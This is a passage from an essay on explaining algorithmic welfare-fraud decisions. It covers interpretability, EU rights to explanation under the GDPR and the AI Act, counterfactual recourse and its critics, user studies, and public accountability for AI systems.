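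Miller also found that people pick out one or two causes rather than listing them all, and that they find statistics less satisfying than causes. "People like you commit fraud 80% of the time" would be a poor answer to the claimant even if it were true. *XAI-P-T* (2020) summarises Miller's account of explanation as a cognitive process followed by a social one. In the first, the explainer generates possible causes, selects among them and evaluates the result. In the second, the explainer passes on the explanation in conversation, and the listener can say which part they already knew. A city could use a chatbot for this conversation, and it could keep answering for as long as the claimant liked, but someone would have to check that its answers were true of the fraud model.

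Using Miller's account as a design manual is risky because it describes how people do explain things, including their bad habits. A listener may be satisfied with a short, familiar cause even when it isn't the important one.

### Unreadable rules and puzzling rules

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), distinguish two complaints about models. A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are too many and too entangled for anyone to follow. It is *nonintuitive* if people can follow the rules but cannot see why the world should work that way.

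The four-row table is not inscrutable, but it is still nonintuitive. A shared address counts much more against someone who reports late than against someone who reports on time. Perhaps organised fraudsters register many false claims at one address and neglect the paperwork. Or perhaps investigators used to visit crowded houses whenever a report was late, and so found more fraud there than among people they never visited. The table would look the same in both cases. Only someone who knew how the city had gathered its old cases could tell the claimant which explanation is right, because a method that examines only the model cannot recover that history.

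Selbst and Barocas conclude that developers should document the choices that went into a model as well as describe its rules, which seems right for the welfare case. They also caution against judging rules by intuition, since a surprising rule may be a real discovery. I think the opposite mistake, accepting a wrong rule because it sounds plausible, should worry the city more in practice than it worries me in the abstract. Late reports sound like a sign of fraud, so hardly anyone will ask whether they really are.

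Even an intuitive account of causes is also different from a justification, which defends a decision by appeal to a norm. "Your reports were late and you share an address" gives causes. "The law allows us to check any claim, and we will go on paying you while we do" is a justification, and it would be the same if the city had chosen claimants at random. Two officials could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether a city may treat shared housing as suspicious. "Why did you investigate me?" can be a request for either causes or a justification, so a claimant who gets only the causes may feel that the city has dodged the question. Whether the city can defend the whole system also concerns people other than the claimant.

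Berry uses the term *understandability* for what formal and causal accounts leave out. It draws on the humanities and social sciences, where scholars study what words and actions mean to people in a particular time and place. In the city's data, a shared address is a column of ones and zeros, but to the people who live there it may be a family home, a hostel or the only room they could afford. An interpretive account would look at how officials came to read all of these as the same warning sign. That would help the claimant more than extra numerical precision, but Berry gives no way to tell when someone has achieved understandability. An engineer can test a claim about the model by changing an input. Historians who interpret the address column differently have no such test, although they can still argue from evidence about what officials did.

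### What people say they want

Research on public attitudes supports some of this and complicates the rest. For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues held five three-hour workshops in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants spent about an hour learning about AI, then discussed imaginary systems for stroke diagnosis, job screening, credit scoring and law enforcement.

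Participants wanted explanations to help them find errors, prepare an appeal and do better next time, among other things. Some regarded an explanation as a sign of respect. Others saw no need for one when the facts were plain, as when a photograph showed a car going through a red light. Others doubted that they would understand an explanation.

They also wanted *negotiability*, a term the researchers coined for the ability to ask a decision maker to go beyond the official criteria. For example, a person might ask for an exception because of a medical emergency, without claiming that the data are wrong or that anyone applied the rules incorrectly. One British participant, who worked in social housing, was happy for a chatbot to tell tenants how to pay their rent, but thought that a tenant who could not pay would always need a human.

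Suppose the claimant's reports were late because the claimant was looking after a dying parent. The model has the facts right, and an explanation of the score would at most show the claimant what to plead about. The claimant needs someone with the authority to close the file. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge an obvious drawback of negotiability, which is that it can bring back the inconsistency and favouritism that institutions automate partly to remove. An American participant spoke warmly of the Old West bank manager who lent to a man because he knew the family, but families the manager did not know presumably did less well.

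The workshops were short and the scenarios hypothetical, and most of the researchers worked for Google or the market research firm Ipsos. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) reports on two longer exercises, citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. The 36 jurors, chosen to resemble the population of England, spent five days hearing expert witnesses and deliberating. For each of four scenarios, they chose between three systems. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, system B was as accurate as the expert and partly explained its decisions, and system C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

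| Scenario | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: no explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

One group compared a kidney match to the lottery, saying "you just need to know that you won". That is the view of a patient who gets the kidney, but the welfare claimant is more like a patient who doesn't get one.

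The jurors' reasons suggest that their preferences depended on how far they believed there was a right answer. They saw no single best person for a job, and one juror thought accuracy mattered less in criminal justice because the data were so subjective. Welfare fraud looks closer to criminal justice than to strokes, since the city's labels record what investigators found and not what claimants did. But no jury considered a welfare case, so this is a guess. The health scenarios also had an advantage because their witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses for recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems. The researchers also made the trade-off between accuracy and explanation a premise of the scenarios. If Rudin is right that readable models are often as accurate on tabular data, the city should not ask voters to choose between the two.

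Larger experiments found a stronger preference for accuracy. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 people in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. Participants rated explainability as more important when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. But they were also more willing to give it up for accuracy in those conditions, although this effect was tiny in the largest study. They chose on a slider that ran from a completely accurate AI that was not at all explainable to a completely explainable AI that was "not at all accurate". The second kind of AI is useless, so it is not surprising that people leaned away from it.

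In a more recent survey of 3,513 UK residents, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), 65% said that procedures for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI, and 61% said the same of information about how a system had reached a decision about them. Only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, yet 59% were concerned about it, up from 44% two years earlier. Respondents did not have to choose between appeals and information, and their comfort does not show that either would protect them. Still, these studies offer a good deal of support for giving people somebody to talk to, and none for a policy of explaining everything to everyone.

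### Hermeneutic harm

People who cannot find out why something happened to them may suffer from not knowing, apart from any harm the event itself caused. Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, call this *hermeneutic harm*, the emotional and psychological pain of being unable, over a long period, to make sense of an event in one's life. They draw on psychological research in which people compare what happened with what they expected of the world. If the two clash, people try to revise either their account of the event or their expectations, and the harm comes when they can do neither.

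The claimant expected honest people to be left alone and then received a fraud letter. The investigation is the primary harm. The claimant may also spend months wondering what they did to deserve it, a secondary harm that could occur even if the model had no faults and the city followed every rule.

Rebera and colleagues imagine a business owner whose bank uses AI to turn down her loan application. In one version, the bank sends her a huge data file she can't open, and a meeting with its IT team doesn't help her understand the decision. In another, a bank manager goes through the application with her, answers her objections and suggests other kinds of credit. She still doesn't get the loan, but she can make sense of the refusal, and the manager has treated her as someone the bank owes an answer. A bad explanation may be worse than none, because it shows people how little of the decision they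 can follow.

The argument is plausible, but it rests mostly on such stories. Rebera and colleagues cite research on relatives of murder victims, whose grief lasted longer when the justice system kept information from them, but their situation is very different from that of someone who gets a welfare letter. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI decisions cause this kind of suffering. The remedy is also expensive. Rebera and colleagues cite the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who thinks that meeting the social demands on explanation would mean keeping the procedures that institutions had before machine learning. A city that bought the model to save money on caseworkers would therefore still have to employ them.

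### Whether anyone needs the model explained

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that the term "interpretability" is unclear and, more importantly, that people generally want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as reliable decisions or the absence of discrimination. If so, they should look for the best way to achieve that goal, which often will not involve understanding the model.

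The city could investigate a random sample of claimants to see whether high scores predict fraud, and compare how often it wrongly investigates different groups. It could also let anyone with a high score have a caseworker review the claim afresh, without seeing the score. None of this requires examining how the model works internally. Woodruff and colleagues reach a similar view from their workshops, where one American participant preferred the most accurate system, with or without an explanation, as long as there was a chance to appeal and discuss the result with someone.

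One reply is that the substitutes depend on explanation more than they seem to. Another American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." This is partly true, because the claimant can send in payslips without knowing anything about the score but is unlikely to think of correcting a wrong address in the city's files. That is a reason to tell people which facts the city used, which is much less than a full account of the model.

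A second reply is that tests find only the faults that someone thought to test for. People found the pneumonia model's asthma problem by reading the model, not by testing it. Krishnan could answer that a better test, such as a trial on new patients, would also have caught the problem. Such a trial might have caught it, but only after patients had been harmed.

The argument from hermeneutic harm is a different kind of reply to Krishnan. If people want an explanation partly to make sense of what happened, or because being owed an answer is part of being treated with respect, then the city can't replace the explanation with an audit. A claimant who learns that the model is 95% accurate and passed its fairness tests still doesn't know why the letter came. This seems to me the best reply to Krishnan, but it addresses a slightly different question.

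It defends explanations that institutions give to people, whereas Krishnan's criticism concerns the interpretability of models. The bank manager satisfied the business owner without mentioning any parameters. But she needed a true account of why the bank had refused, and with an opaque model she might not have had one.

### Comforting and false

That last condition matters because a false account can be just as comforting as a true one. Rebera and colleagues acknowledge that if an account is coherent and fits a person's view of the world, its truth is "of secondary importance" to sense-making, and that a label such as "bad luck" can be enough.

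Suppose the city lies to the claimant and says it picked them at random. This explanation is simple and courteous, fits what they already believe about themselves and about bureaucracies, and would probably spare them months of worry. It also removes any reason to ask what the city has on file or why it suspects people who share a home. So a false explanation can be meaningful in the sense that it makes someone feel they understand. It fails in Scriven's sense because the claimant still has the gap in their understanding and has only stopped noticing it.

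Selective truths are probably more common than outright lies. A city that always cited the late reports and never the shared address would steer claimants towards blaming themselves. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations should provide under EU data protection law, legal and technical experts raised this kind of concern when they considered whether the provider of an explanation intends to clarify or confuse.

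Intentions are hard to prove, so it helps to have a test that can tell explanation from persuasion without relying on them. Persuasion aims at acceptance, and it works equally well whether or not the decision was right. An explanation should make people more likely to accept good decisions and less likely to accept bad ones. Researchers can check this by planting errors, for example by giving some participants a decision based on the wrong address and counting how many object. Surveys of trust and satisfaction cannot distinguish explanation from persuasion, since a persuasive falsehood would score well on both. The friendly bank manager's explanation would need to pass the same test. Rebera and colleagues allow that the business owner might come to terms with the refusal even if the bank's criteria were unfair, which would benefit the bank.

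## What an explanation lets one person do: legal rights and recourse

Even if the city's explanation is true, clear and courteous, a claimant whose letter says they are suspected of fraud will probably want to do something about it. They might contest the decision by getting an official or a court to review it, or they might put up with the investigation and try to score below 0.60 next time. XAI researchers call the second option *recourse*, meaning the ability to reverse an unfavourable decision by changing something within one's control. Outside the field, having recourse usually means being able to complain to someone. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) warn in *Explanation Hacking* that borrowing the word may make the technical kind look more ethical than it is.

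Contestation and recourse need different information. A claimant who seeks recourse, in this case a lower score, can use advice such as "Hand in your reports on time." But to argue that the city should not count flatmates against anyone, a claimant must know that having flatmates raises the score.

### What the GDPR gives the claimant

European law mainly addresses people's ability to contest decisions. Article 22 of the EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest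 the decision. A welfare office would more likely rely on a law that authorises the decision, and that law must contain suitable safeguards.

Under Article 15, people can ask an organisation for the data it holds on them. If it makes automated decisions of this kind, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Recital 71 lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards, but neither article mentions an explanation. Courts use recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, to interpret the articles, but recitals are not binding on their own.

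A city could try to avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker sign off every investigation, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in a 2023 case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, producing a score counts as an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into or end a contract. The claimant would still have to persuade a court that the same reasoning covers a caseworker who nearly always follows the score.

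### The dispute over a right to explanation

Lawyers and computer scientists argued for years about whether the regulation created a right to explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the argument in 2016 by writing that it effectively would. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it did not. Only the non-binding recital mentioned an explanation of a particular decision, and legislators had considered including such a right in the binding text but left it out. Wachter and her colleagues read the binding articles as requiring only a general description of how a system works, which an organisation could write before making any decisions about people.

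Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles objected in 2017 that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who asks for it, and that it should help them use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. If so, the binding text contains a right to explanation without calling it one. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted the same year that the right would do much good even if it existed. Most people lack the time and expertise to challenge an organisation over its algorithms, so Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties that the organisation must meet before it uses a system.

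### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice settled much of the legal question in 2025, in a case that also shows why Edwards and Veale were worried. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that anything more was a trade secret.

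In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so because it held that the firm had met its duty, although the firm had told CK nothing more. CK went back to court. The information she had received showed her credit standing to be very good, which did not explain why she could not get a €10 phone contract.

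An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed disclosures that would have come close to handing over the model. The expert thought the firm should give CK the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also thought the firm should list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

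In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach, holding that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system worked and of the result it reached about them. Its reasoning was close to that of Selbst and Powles: people cannot make full use of a right to contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, however complex the system is. Sending a formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that, in a case like CK's, it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

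The Court also ruled that an organisation that wants to keep information secret as a trade secret must show it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether it stays secret. Austria had a rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule.

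The words "actually applied" matter to engineers because they seem to rule out an explanation that is merely plausible. That is a problem for any organisation that relies on a post-hoc method whose faithfulness nobody can measure. CK, however, would have trouble noticing an unfaithful explanation. The expert's list of other people's scores would have given her a way to check, but under the ruling much of the checking may fall to an authority or a court that has seen information she has not.

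CK won the point of law more than five years after the federal court's decision, and the case then went back to Vienna. Few people would go to that much trouble over a phone contract, and a claimant whose benefits are at stake may not be able to. Other people can now rely on the ruling without going through the same litigation, but they still have to know about the right, ask for an explanation, and recognise a bad answer.

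### The AI Act adds a second right

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that uses an AI system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, only that the organisation based it on the system's output. The right would therefore still apply if a city had a caseworker make the final decision based on that output.

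It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July, postponed many of the Act's duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties on those who make and use them, now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and is not among the exceptions listed in the amended Act's *Article 113*, which sets the dates, so it has formally applied since the general date of 2 August 2026.

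A city that received a request today could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so the right covers no system before December 2027. The claimant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which is already public, and that legislators had an obvious opportunity to postpone the right but did not take it. The wording favors the claimant, but no court seems to have decided the question.

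### Why counterfactuals looked like the answer

Counterfactual explanations will appeal to a city that has to explain thousands of decisions concisely and without giving away its supplier's model. A counterfactual can be a single sentence, needs no statistical training to read, and discloses little about the model. Wachter had denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, but later in 2017 she, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed that organisations should offer counterfactuals anyway. These were meant to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better result.

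They also resemble the way people explain things to each other. In *“What if…?”-explanations*, the legal scholar Katja de Vries remarks that students who dispute a grade have never asked for a brain scan of the examiner or a record of every exam the examiner has marked. They want to know how they could have done better.

The Court of Justice's suggestion is similar. For the fraud model, the city could follow it by telling the claimant what they would have scored with punctual reports, with a separate address, and with both. Together with the claimant's own 0.80, these three scores describe the whole model, but only because it has just two inputs. De Vries considers an online seller whom a platform has banned as a suspected fraudster, and lists several possible counterfactuals, including working fewer nights, getting better reviews, opening a bank account in the EU and having a different profile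 picture. Somebody must pick one or a few, and de Vries objects to presenting that choice as neutral mathematics.

### Recourse and the ability to plan

The main philosophical argument for recourse, published by Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano in 2020, concerns *temporally extended agency*, the ability to make long-term plans and carry them out. Such plans depend on smaller ones. Someone who wants to become a nurse may need a loan for the fees, and a steady job to qualify for the loan. They can choose sensibly only if they know in advance which steps are likely to work. If an opaque system refuses the loan, and they can't foresee or reverse the decision, they may lose the whole plan.

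Recourse lets a person get an unfavourable decision reversed. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think it also has a broader benefit, because a person with recourse could have reversed unfavourable decisions in other circumstances too. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh quote the line that such a person "need not passively suffer the slings and arrows of outrageous fortune".

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, makes a related argument using an invented system called GOV-1, which selects people for all government jobs more reliably than any alternative. Applicants who don't know its selection criteria cannot sensibly decide what to study or what experience to get. This would be true even if GOV-1 were fair and someone double-checked its results. The argument is a good answer to Krishnan's suggestion that tests can replace explanation, because an audit might assure a school-leaver that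 GOV-1 picks the right people but would not help them choose a degree.

Vaassen points out that people can use such information before a decision as well as after it. The claimant would have gained more from a notice, when first applying for benefits, that late reports can lead to an investigation. This argument is somewhat awkward for supporters of counterfactuals, because it supports knowing what a system takes into account, and a published list of criteria might provide that better than a sentence in a rejection letter.

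The advice in a counterfactual is also reliable only as long as the organisation keeps the same model. If the city retrained its model every spring, a claimant who moved out of a shared flat in the winter could find that the new version gave weight to something else. And changing one fact in real life tends to change others. Someone who takes a better-paid job to qualify for a loan starts again at zero years with their employer, which the lender may count against them.

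The city has its own reason to be wary, because a dishonest claimant who starts filing on time will score 0.30 and escape notice without becoming any more honest. Recourse benefits everyone only if the change that improves the score also improves what the score is meant to measure.

### Pamuk's objection: power to and power over

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, accepts that recourse gives people something and argues that they pay for it. Her argument uses a distinction between *power to*, which is the ability to bring about what one wants, and *power over*, which is the ability to change what someone else does. It can be set out in five steps:

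1. A correct counterfactual tells a person how to get a result they want, which increases their power to get it.
2. It discloses very little about the reasons for the decision or the reliability of the system. The person cannot judge the advice, only follow it or not, so anyone who follows it takes it on authority.
3. Many different changes would usually have reversed the decision, and the people who design or run the system determine which ones the person hears about.
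4. If the result is important enough, ignoring the advice is not a real option.
5. Those who select the advice can therefore change how the person behaves, which means that they have power over the person.

Pamuk argues that selecting the advice more carefully would not solve the problem. If officials choose what they think is best for the person, they are being paternalistic. If the software picks the smallest change, or picks at random, nobody has considered the person's interests. The person can't tell which has happened, so they will experience the power as domination. Pamuk borrows the phrase "empowering subjection" from the philosopher Arash Abizadeh, who uses it for people who gain abilities by submitting to a leader. Abizadeh's point is that the gain can be real, but Pamuk uses the phrase to stress that "empowering subjection is still subjection".

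Some US child protection authorities use models such as the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Pamuk imagines such a system generating counterfactuals for parents whose child the state has taken away or might take away. The advice could be to keep appointments and clean the house, or to stop drinking, get psychiatric treatment or move. Hardly any parent would refuse, so they would reorganise their lives even though the system could not provide a reason why moving house, for example, would help. Most of these parents would be poor, because these agencies deal mostly with poor families.

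Human social workers already give parents conditions like these. Pamuk thinks the algorithmic version is worse for three reasons. Parents can argue with a social worker, a human's conditions are more likely to make sense to them, and people who comply with a model make it more accurate, which makes it harder to reform. The first reason is strong if the system replaces the social worker but weak if it only advises one. The third seems doubtful, because the model's predictions will get worse if parents make the recommended changes and their children are no safer. The dishonest claimant who learns to file on time also makes the fraud score less accurate.

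The best reply to Pamuk is that people are still better off with recourse than with no explanation. If the agency tells the parents nothing, it has the same power to keep their child, and they have less idea of what would satisfy it. Withholding an explanation also doesn't leave people free to live as they like. The Canadian visa applicants on Reddit were also rearranging their affairs to please a decision maker they did not understand, with only strangers' advice to guide them.

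Pamuk could answer that if the agency says nothing, the state at least does not choose which part of someone's life to rearrange. This is true, and a reason to be careful about advice such as moving house. But steps 2 and 3 of her argument depend on what the letter leaves out, and an agency can add much of it. It can give the main reasons for the decision, list several possible changes, state how it chose them, and name a person who has the authority to disagree. Pamuk allows that counterfactuals need not be a problem if people could have a complete set. That is possible for the fraud model, which is small, but not for a model with hundreds of inputs. Each additional counterfactual also discloses more about the model, which many institutions hoped to avoid.

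So the objection is stronger against a letter that contains a single piece of advice than against a fuller one, but part of it applies to both. Even a complete set of counterfactuals attributes the decision to something about the claimant, and shows only how to do better under the city's criteria. A claimant who thinks the criteria are wrong needs other people and a different kind of explanation.

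### Testing the advice on people

Researchers have developed many ways to generate counterfactuals but have seldom checked whether they help. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos report more than 350 algorithms and cite a survey of over 100 methods that found only 21% had been tested with users. They also ran three experiments, each with about 100 people recruited online.

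Participants acted as careers advisers to students whom an employer had turned down for a paid internship. Each student had a CV with zero to five stars in each of four skills. The participant chose up to four courses over the next three semesters, and each course added a star. The aim was to get the student accepted on a second application, and quickly, because the students were struggling with rent and might face eviction. Participants earned a bonus of ten cents for a successful plan that took one semester, five cents for two and one cent for three.

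In the first experiment, some rejection letters contained a counterfactual, an example of star ratings that would have succeeded. Others contained *reason codes*, a list of the three most important skills in order, similar to what lenders already use. The experiment also varied the timetable. In half the tasks, the courses the counterfactual pointed to fitted into two semesters. In the other half they took three, although a different set of courses would have succeeded in two. The model that generated the advice had no information about the timetable, much as a bank's model has none about an applicant's childcare.

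Counterfactuals and reason codes led to about the same share of accepted applications. Participants given counterfactuals took slightly less time when the timetable suited the advice (2.00 semesters against 2.08), but much longer when it did not. In that case, they mostly followed their example and accepted the delay, while those given reason codes more often moved on to the next skill on the list.

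The second experiment replaced the counterfactual with a bar chart of how much each skill mattered, in the style of SHAP or LIME. The third used two counterfactuals instead of one. Each row of the table lists the figure for the named explanation first, then the figure for reason codes.

| Explanation tested | Applications accepted | Semesters needed when the timetable did not suit the advice |
|---|---|---|
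| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.90 / 2.47 |
| Bar chart of importance | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.62 / 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.95 / 2.36 |

Only showing participants two counterfactuals clearly raised the acceptance rate. When one of the two suited the timetable, participants were also faster, taking 2.13 semesters instead of 2.34. When neither did, participants still tended to follow one, and some felt they had no choice. These results are a small piece of evidence for Pamuk's second and fourth steps, and the participants were risking only a few cents.

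At the end of each experiment, about three-quarters of participants said they preferred the counterfactual explanation to reason codes, even though it had led to slower plans when the timetable did not suit the advice. An institution that based its letters on what people said they liked would therefore use the counterfactual.

The experiments have clear limits. Participants were advising invented students, and the researchers designed the awkward timetable to make following the advice a disadvantage. In those tasks, only one of the seven successful sets of courses fitted into two semesters. The results therefore show that counterfactuals can cause people to miss a better option, but not how often this happens. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that the awkward timetable is the more realistic one because no model includes every fact about a person's life, which is hard to dispute. They also assumed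 throughout that the employer would not reveal its full rule, which participants could have used to work out the best plan themselves.

If the problem is that someone else selects the counterfactuals, one remedy could be to let people select their own. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026), tested something like this in a Karlsruhe laboratory with 64 students, most of whom had no background in explainable AI. For half an hour, the students tried to work out how a model classified cases described by letters and numbers with no real-world meaning. They could all ask for as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked. For one group, the software always generated the sets in the same way. For a second group, it varied the settings at random. The third group had sliders to make a feature less likely to change or prevent it from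 changing.

The students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but their scores on the test of understanding the model were not significantly different. All the groups averaged between 7.4 and 7.7 out of 10. Those with sliders reported the most mental effort and frustration, and they rated their own understanding at 3.05 out of 7, compared with 4.27 for those with fixed settings.

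With only about 21 students in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The task was also easy. Students with sliders ruled out about a third of the features on average, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as a way of keeping the task manageable. Because the features were called A to E, the students had no reason from their own lives to rule out one rather than another, whereas a claimant who cannot move house would know immediately which slider to use. Still, the result counts against the assumption that more control is always kinder. A city that offered claimants sliders in place of a caseworker would give them more work.

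### When the useful answer hides the main reason

Some researchers think the best explanation to give is one that offers recourse. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this view "recourse-first" and argue against it with the case of a bank that refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. The applicant would have got the loan with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. They would also have got it if they had been five to ten years younger, and age was the factor that weighed most in the decision.

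A system designed for recourse would leave out age because nobody can become younger, just as it would have left out race for the law students. It would send only the advice about money. The applicant might then spend years paying off debt without learning that the bank had turned them down mainly for being close to retirement. They would also miss a possible ground for a legal challenge. Wachter and colleagues hoped that one counterfactual could serve understanding, contestation and recourse, but here the advice suited to recourse omits what the applicant needs to understand and contest the decision. The Court of Justice did not limit its suggestion to data that a person can change, so a bank that left out age would find little support in the judgment.

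Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also object that recourse shifts responsibility to the people affected. They imagine tenants who ask why a fire spread so quickly through their building. The true answer is that the developer broke the safety rules by using flammable materials. An answer designed for recourse would have to mention something the tenants could have done, such as replacing the books and furniture along their walls with fountains. They admit that the example is absurd, but the letter that tells a claimant to stop sharing a flat is fairly similar.

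They also object to what the advice takes for granted. "If you had been an engineer instead of a teacher" ignores the cost of retraining and the state of the job market. Advice to cut non-essential spending requires someone to decide whether church donations are essential. A complex model may also have thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, so an organisation can search for one that suits it. They call this *explanation hacking*, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a publishable result. A bank could even give the applicant one true explanation and the regulator another.

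Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would prioritise understanding over recourse, and have organisations disclose the factors at the core of a decision whether or not anyone can change them. They offer no method for identifying these factors, and they accept that there is no single objective measure of which counterfactual is closest to the real case. An organisation that wanted to hide something could therefore manipulate its choice of core factors as well. But it would at least have to defend a claim about what mattered most, and an auditor with access to the model could test that claim.

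A letter with enough room could give the 65-year-old both answers, stating that age counted most against the application and that lower debt and a higher income would still have outweighed it. The applicant could then take the first answer to a lawyer and the second to a financial adviser. If they acted only on the second and were approved, the bank would go on marking down everyone else their age.

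## What a public needs to hold an AI system to account

The bank that marked down older applicants could keep doing so because each of them got a separate letter about a separate loan. The invented city benefits in the same way. Under its model, only claimants who both report late and share an address score above 0.60, so everyone the city investigates shares an address. No claimant could learn this from their own letter, however good it was. If several hundred of them compared letters, they might notice the pattern and would probably want to know whether the city should treat people in shared housing this way at all.

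### Explanatory publics

In *Explanatory Publics*, Berry (2023) uses the title term for citizens who are able to ask for explanations and entitled to an answer. This extends the idea of the public sphere, in which citizens discuss and criticise the institutions that govern them. Berry adds that citizens should also be able to demand that those institutions explain themselves and the digital technologies they use.

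To hold an AI system to account, a public needs what Berry calls explanatory thought, the ability to ask "why" about the computer systems that structure people's lives. A state that wants to count as democratic must make sure its citizens can develop this ability. The public also needs a *social right to explanation*. EU data protection law gives a right to a "data subject", one person asking about their own data. Berry thinks this legal right matters and has opened the way to a broader claim, which people could use to challenge the norms behind a system. The claimant can use the legal right to ask why they scored 0.80, while a tenants' association whose members have never applied for benefits could use a social right to ask why a shared address counts against anyone.

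Berry argues that the software industry profits from hiding how its products work and defends this as convenience for the user. Trying to opt out of data collection on the Huffington Post's website took him three hours. The site listed 29 companies that collected data, and a link to Google's advertising partners led to 163 more. Hardly anyone will exercise a right to refuse that takes three hours per website, so individual choice does little to restrain data collection. Berry also expects institutions that depend on inexplicable systems to lose legitimacy, as people come to see them as remote and unable to correct themselves.

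Berry's most concrete proposal is that a public should be able to "walk" through the steps that led to a contentious decision and then discuss whether it was acceptable. Berry seems to mean the steps of the algorithm. People at a public meeting would learn nothing from following those steps in a model with millions of parameters. The idea works better if the steps are things people did. In the welfare case, the walk could start with the council's decision to look for fraud and continue through the choice of old cases, the training, the 0.60 threshold and the caseworker's decision to open a file. Someone could object at any of these points.

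Berry does not specify who would lead the walk, whether the city would have to attend, or who could order a change afterward. He relies on education and "capacity-building" to create explanatory publics and says little about institutions. This is a serious gap, because citizens could become very good at asking for explanations while nobody is obliged to give them. Citizens would also need some idea of what counts as a sufficient answer.

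### Why publishing the model is not enough

Publishing everything it has may not be enough for a city to satisfy such a public. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) sets out ten limits of this approach, the most basic being that exposure changes nothing if the people exposed have no reason to care. Data brokers, who trade in personal information, have so far survived a great deal of bad publicity. When a practice continues after it is exposed, the public may become more cynical. Organisations can also hide things by disclosing too much, such as by answering a records request with hundreds of reams of paper. Systems also change, so code that the city published last spring may describe a model it no longer uses.

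Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people, rules and institutions connected to a system's software as well as the software itself. They accept that holding a system to account may require access to its code, but they complain that people equate seeing the code with having some control over it.

Pamuk goes further and argues that disclosure can create a new kind of dependence. She considers disclosure that combines documents about the model with the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP, and finds two faults in it. First, whoever builds a surrogate model, such as LIME's, has to decide which parts of the original model to reproduce closely and which to approximate. This gives the public a second set of expert judgements to worry about, and a builder with something to hide can exploit those judgements. Second, the material gives lay readers parameters and charts they can't interpret,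 but not the knowledge of each method's weaknesses that they would need to read the charts correctly.

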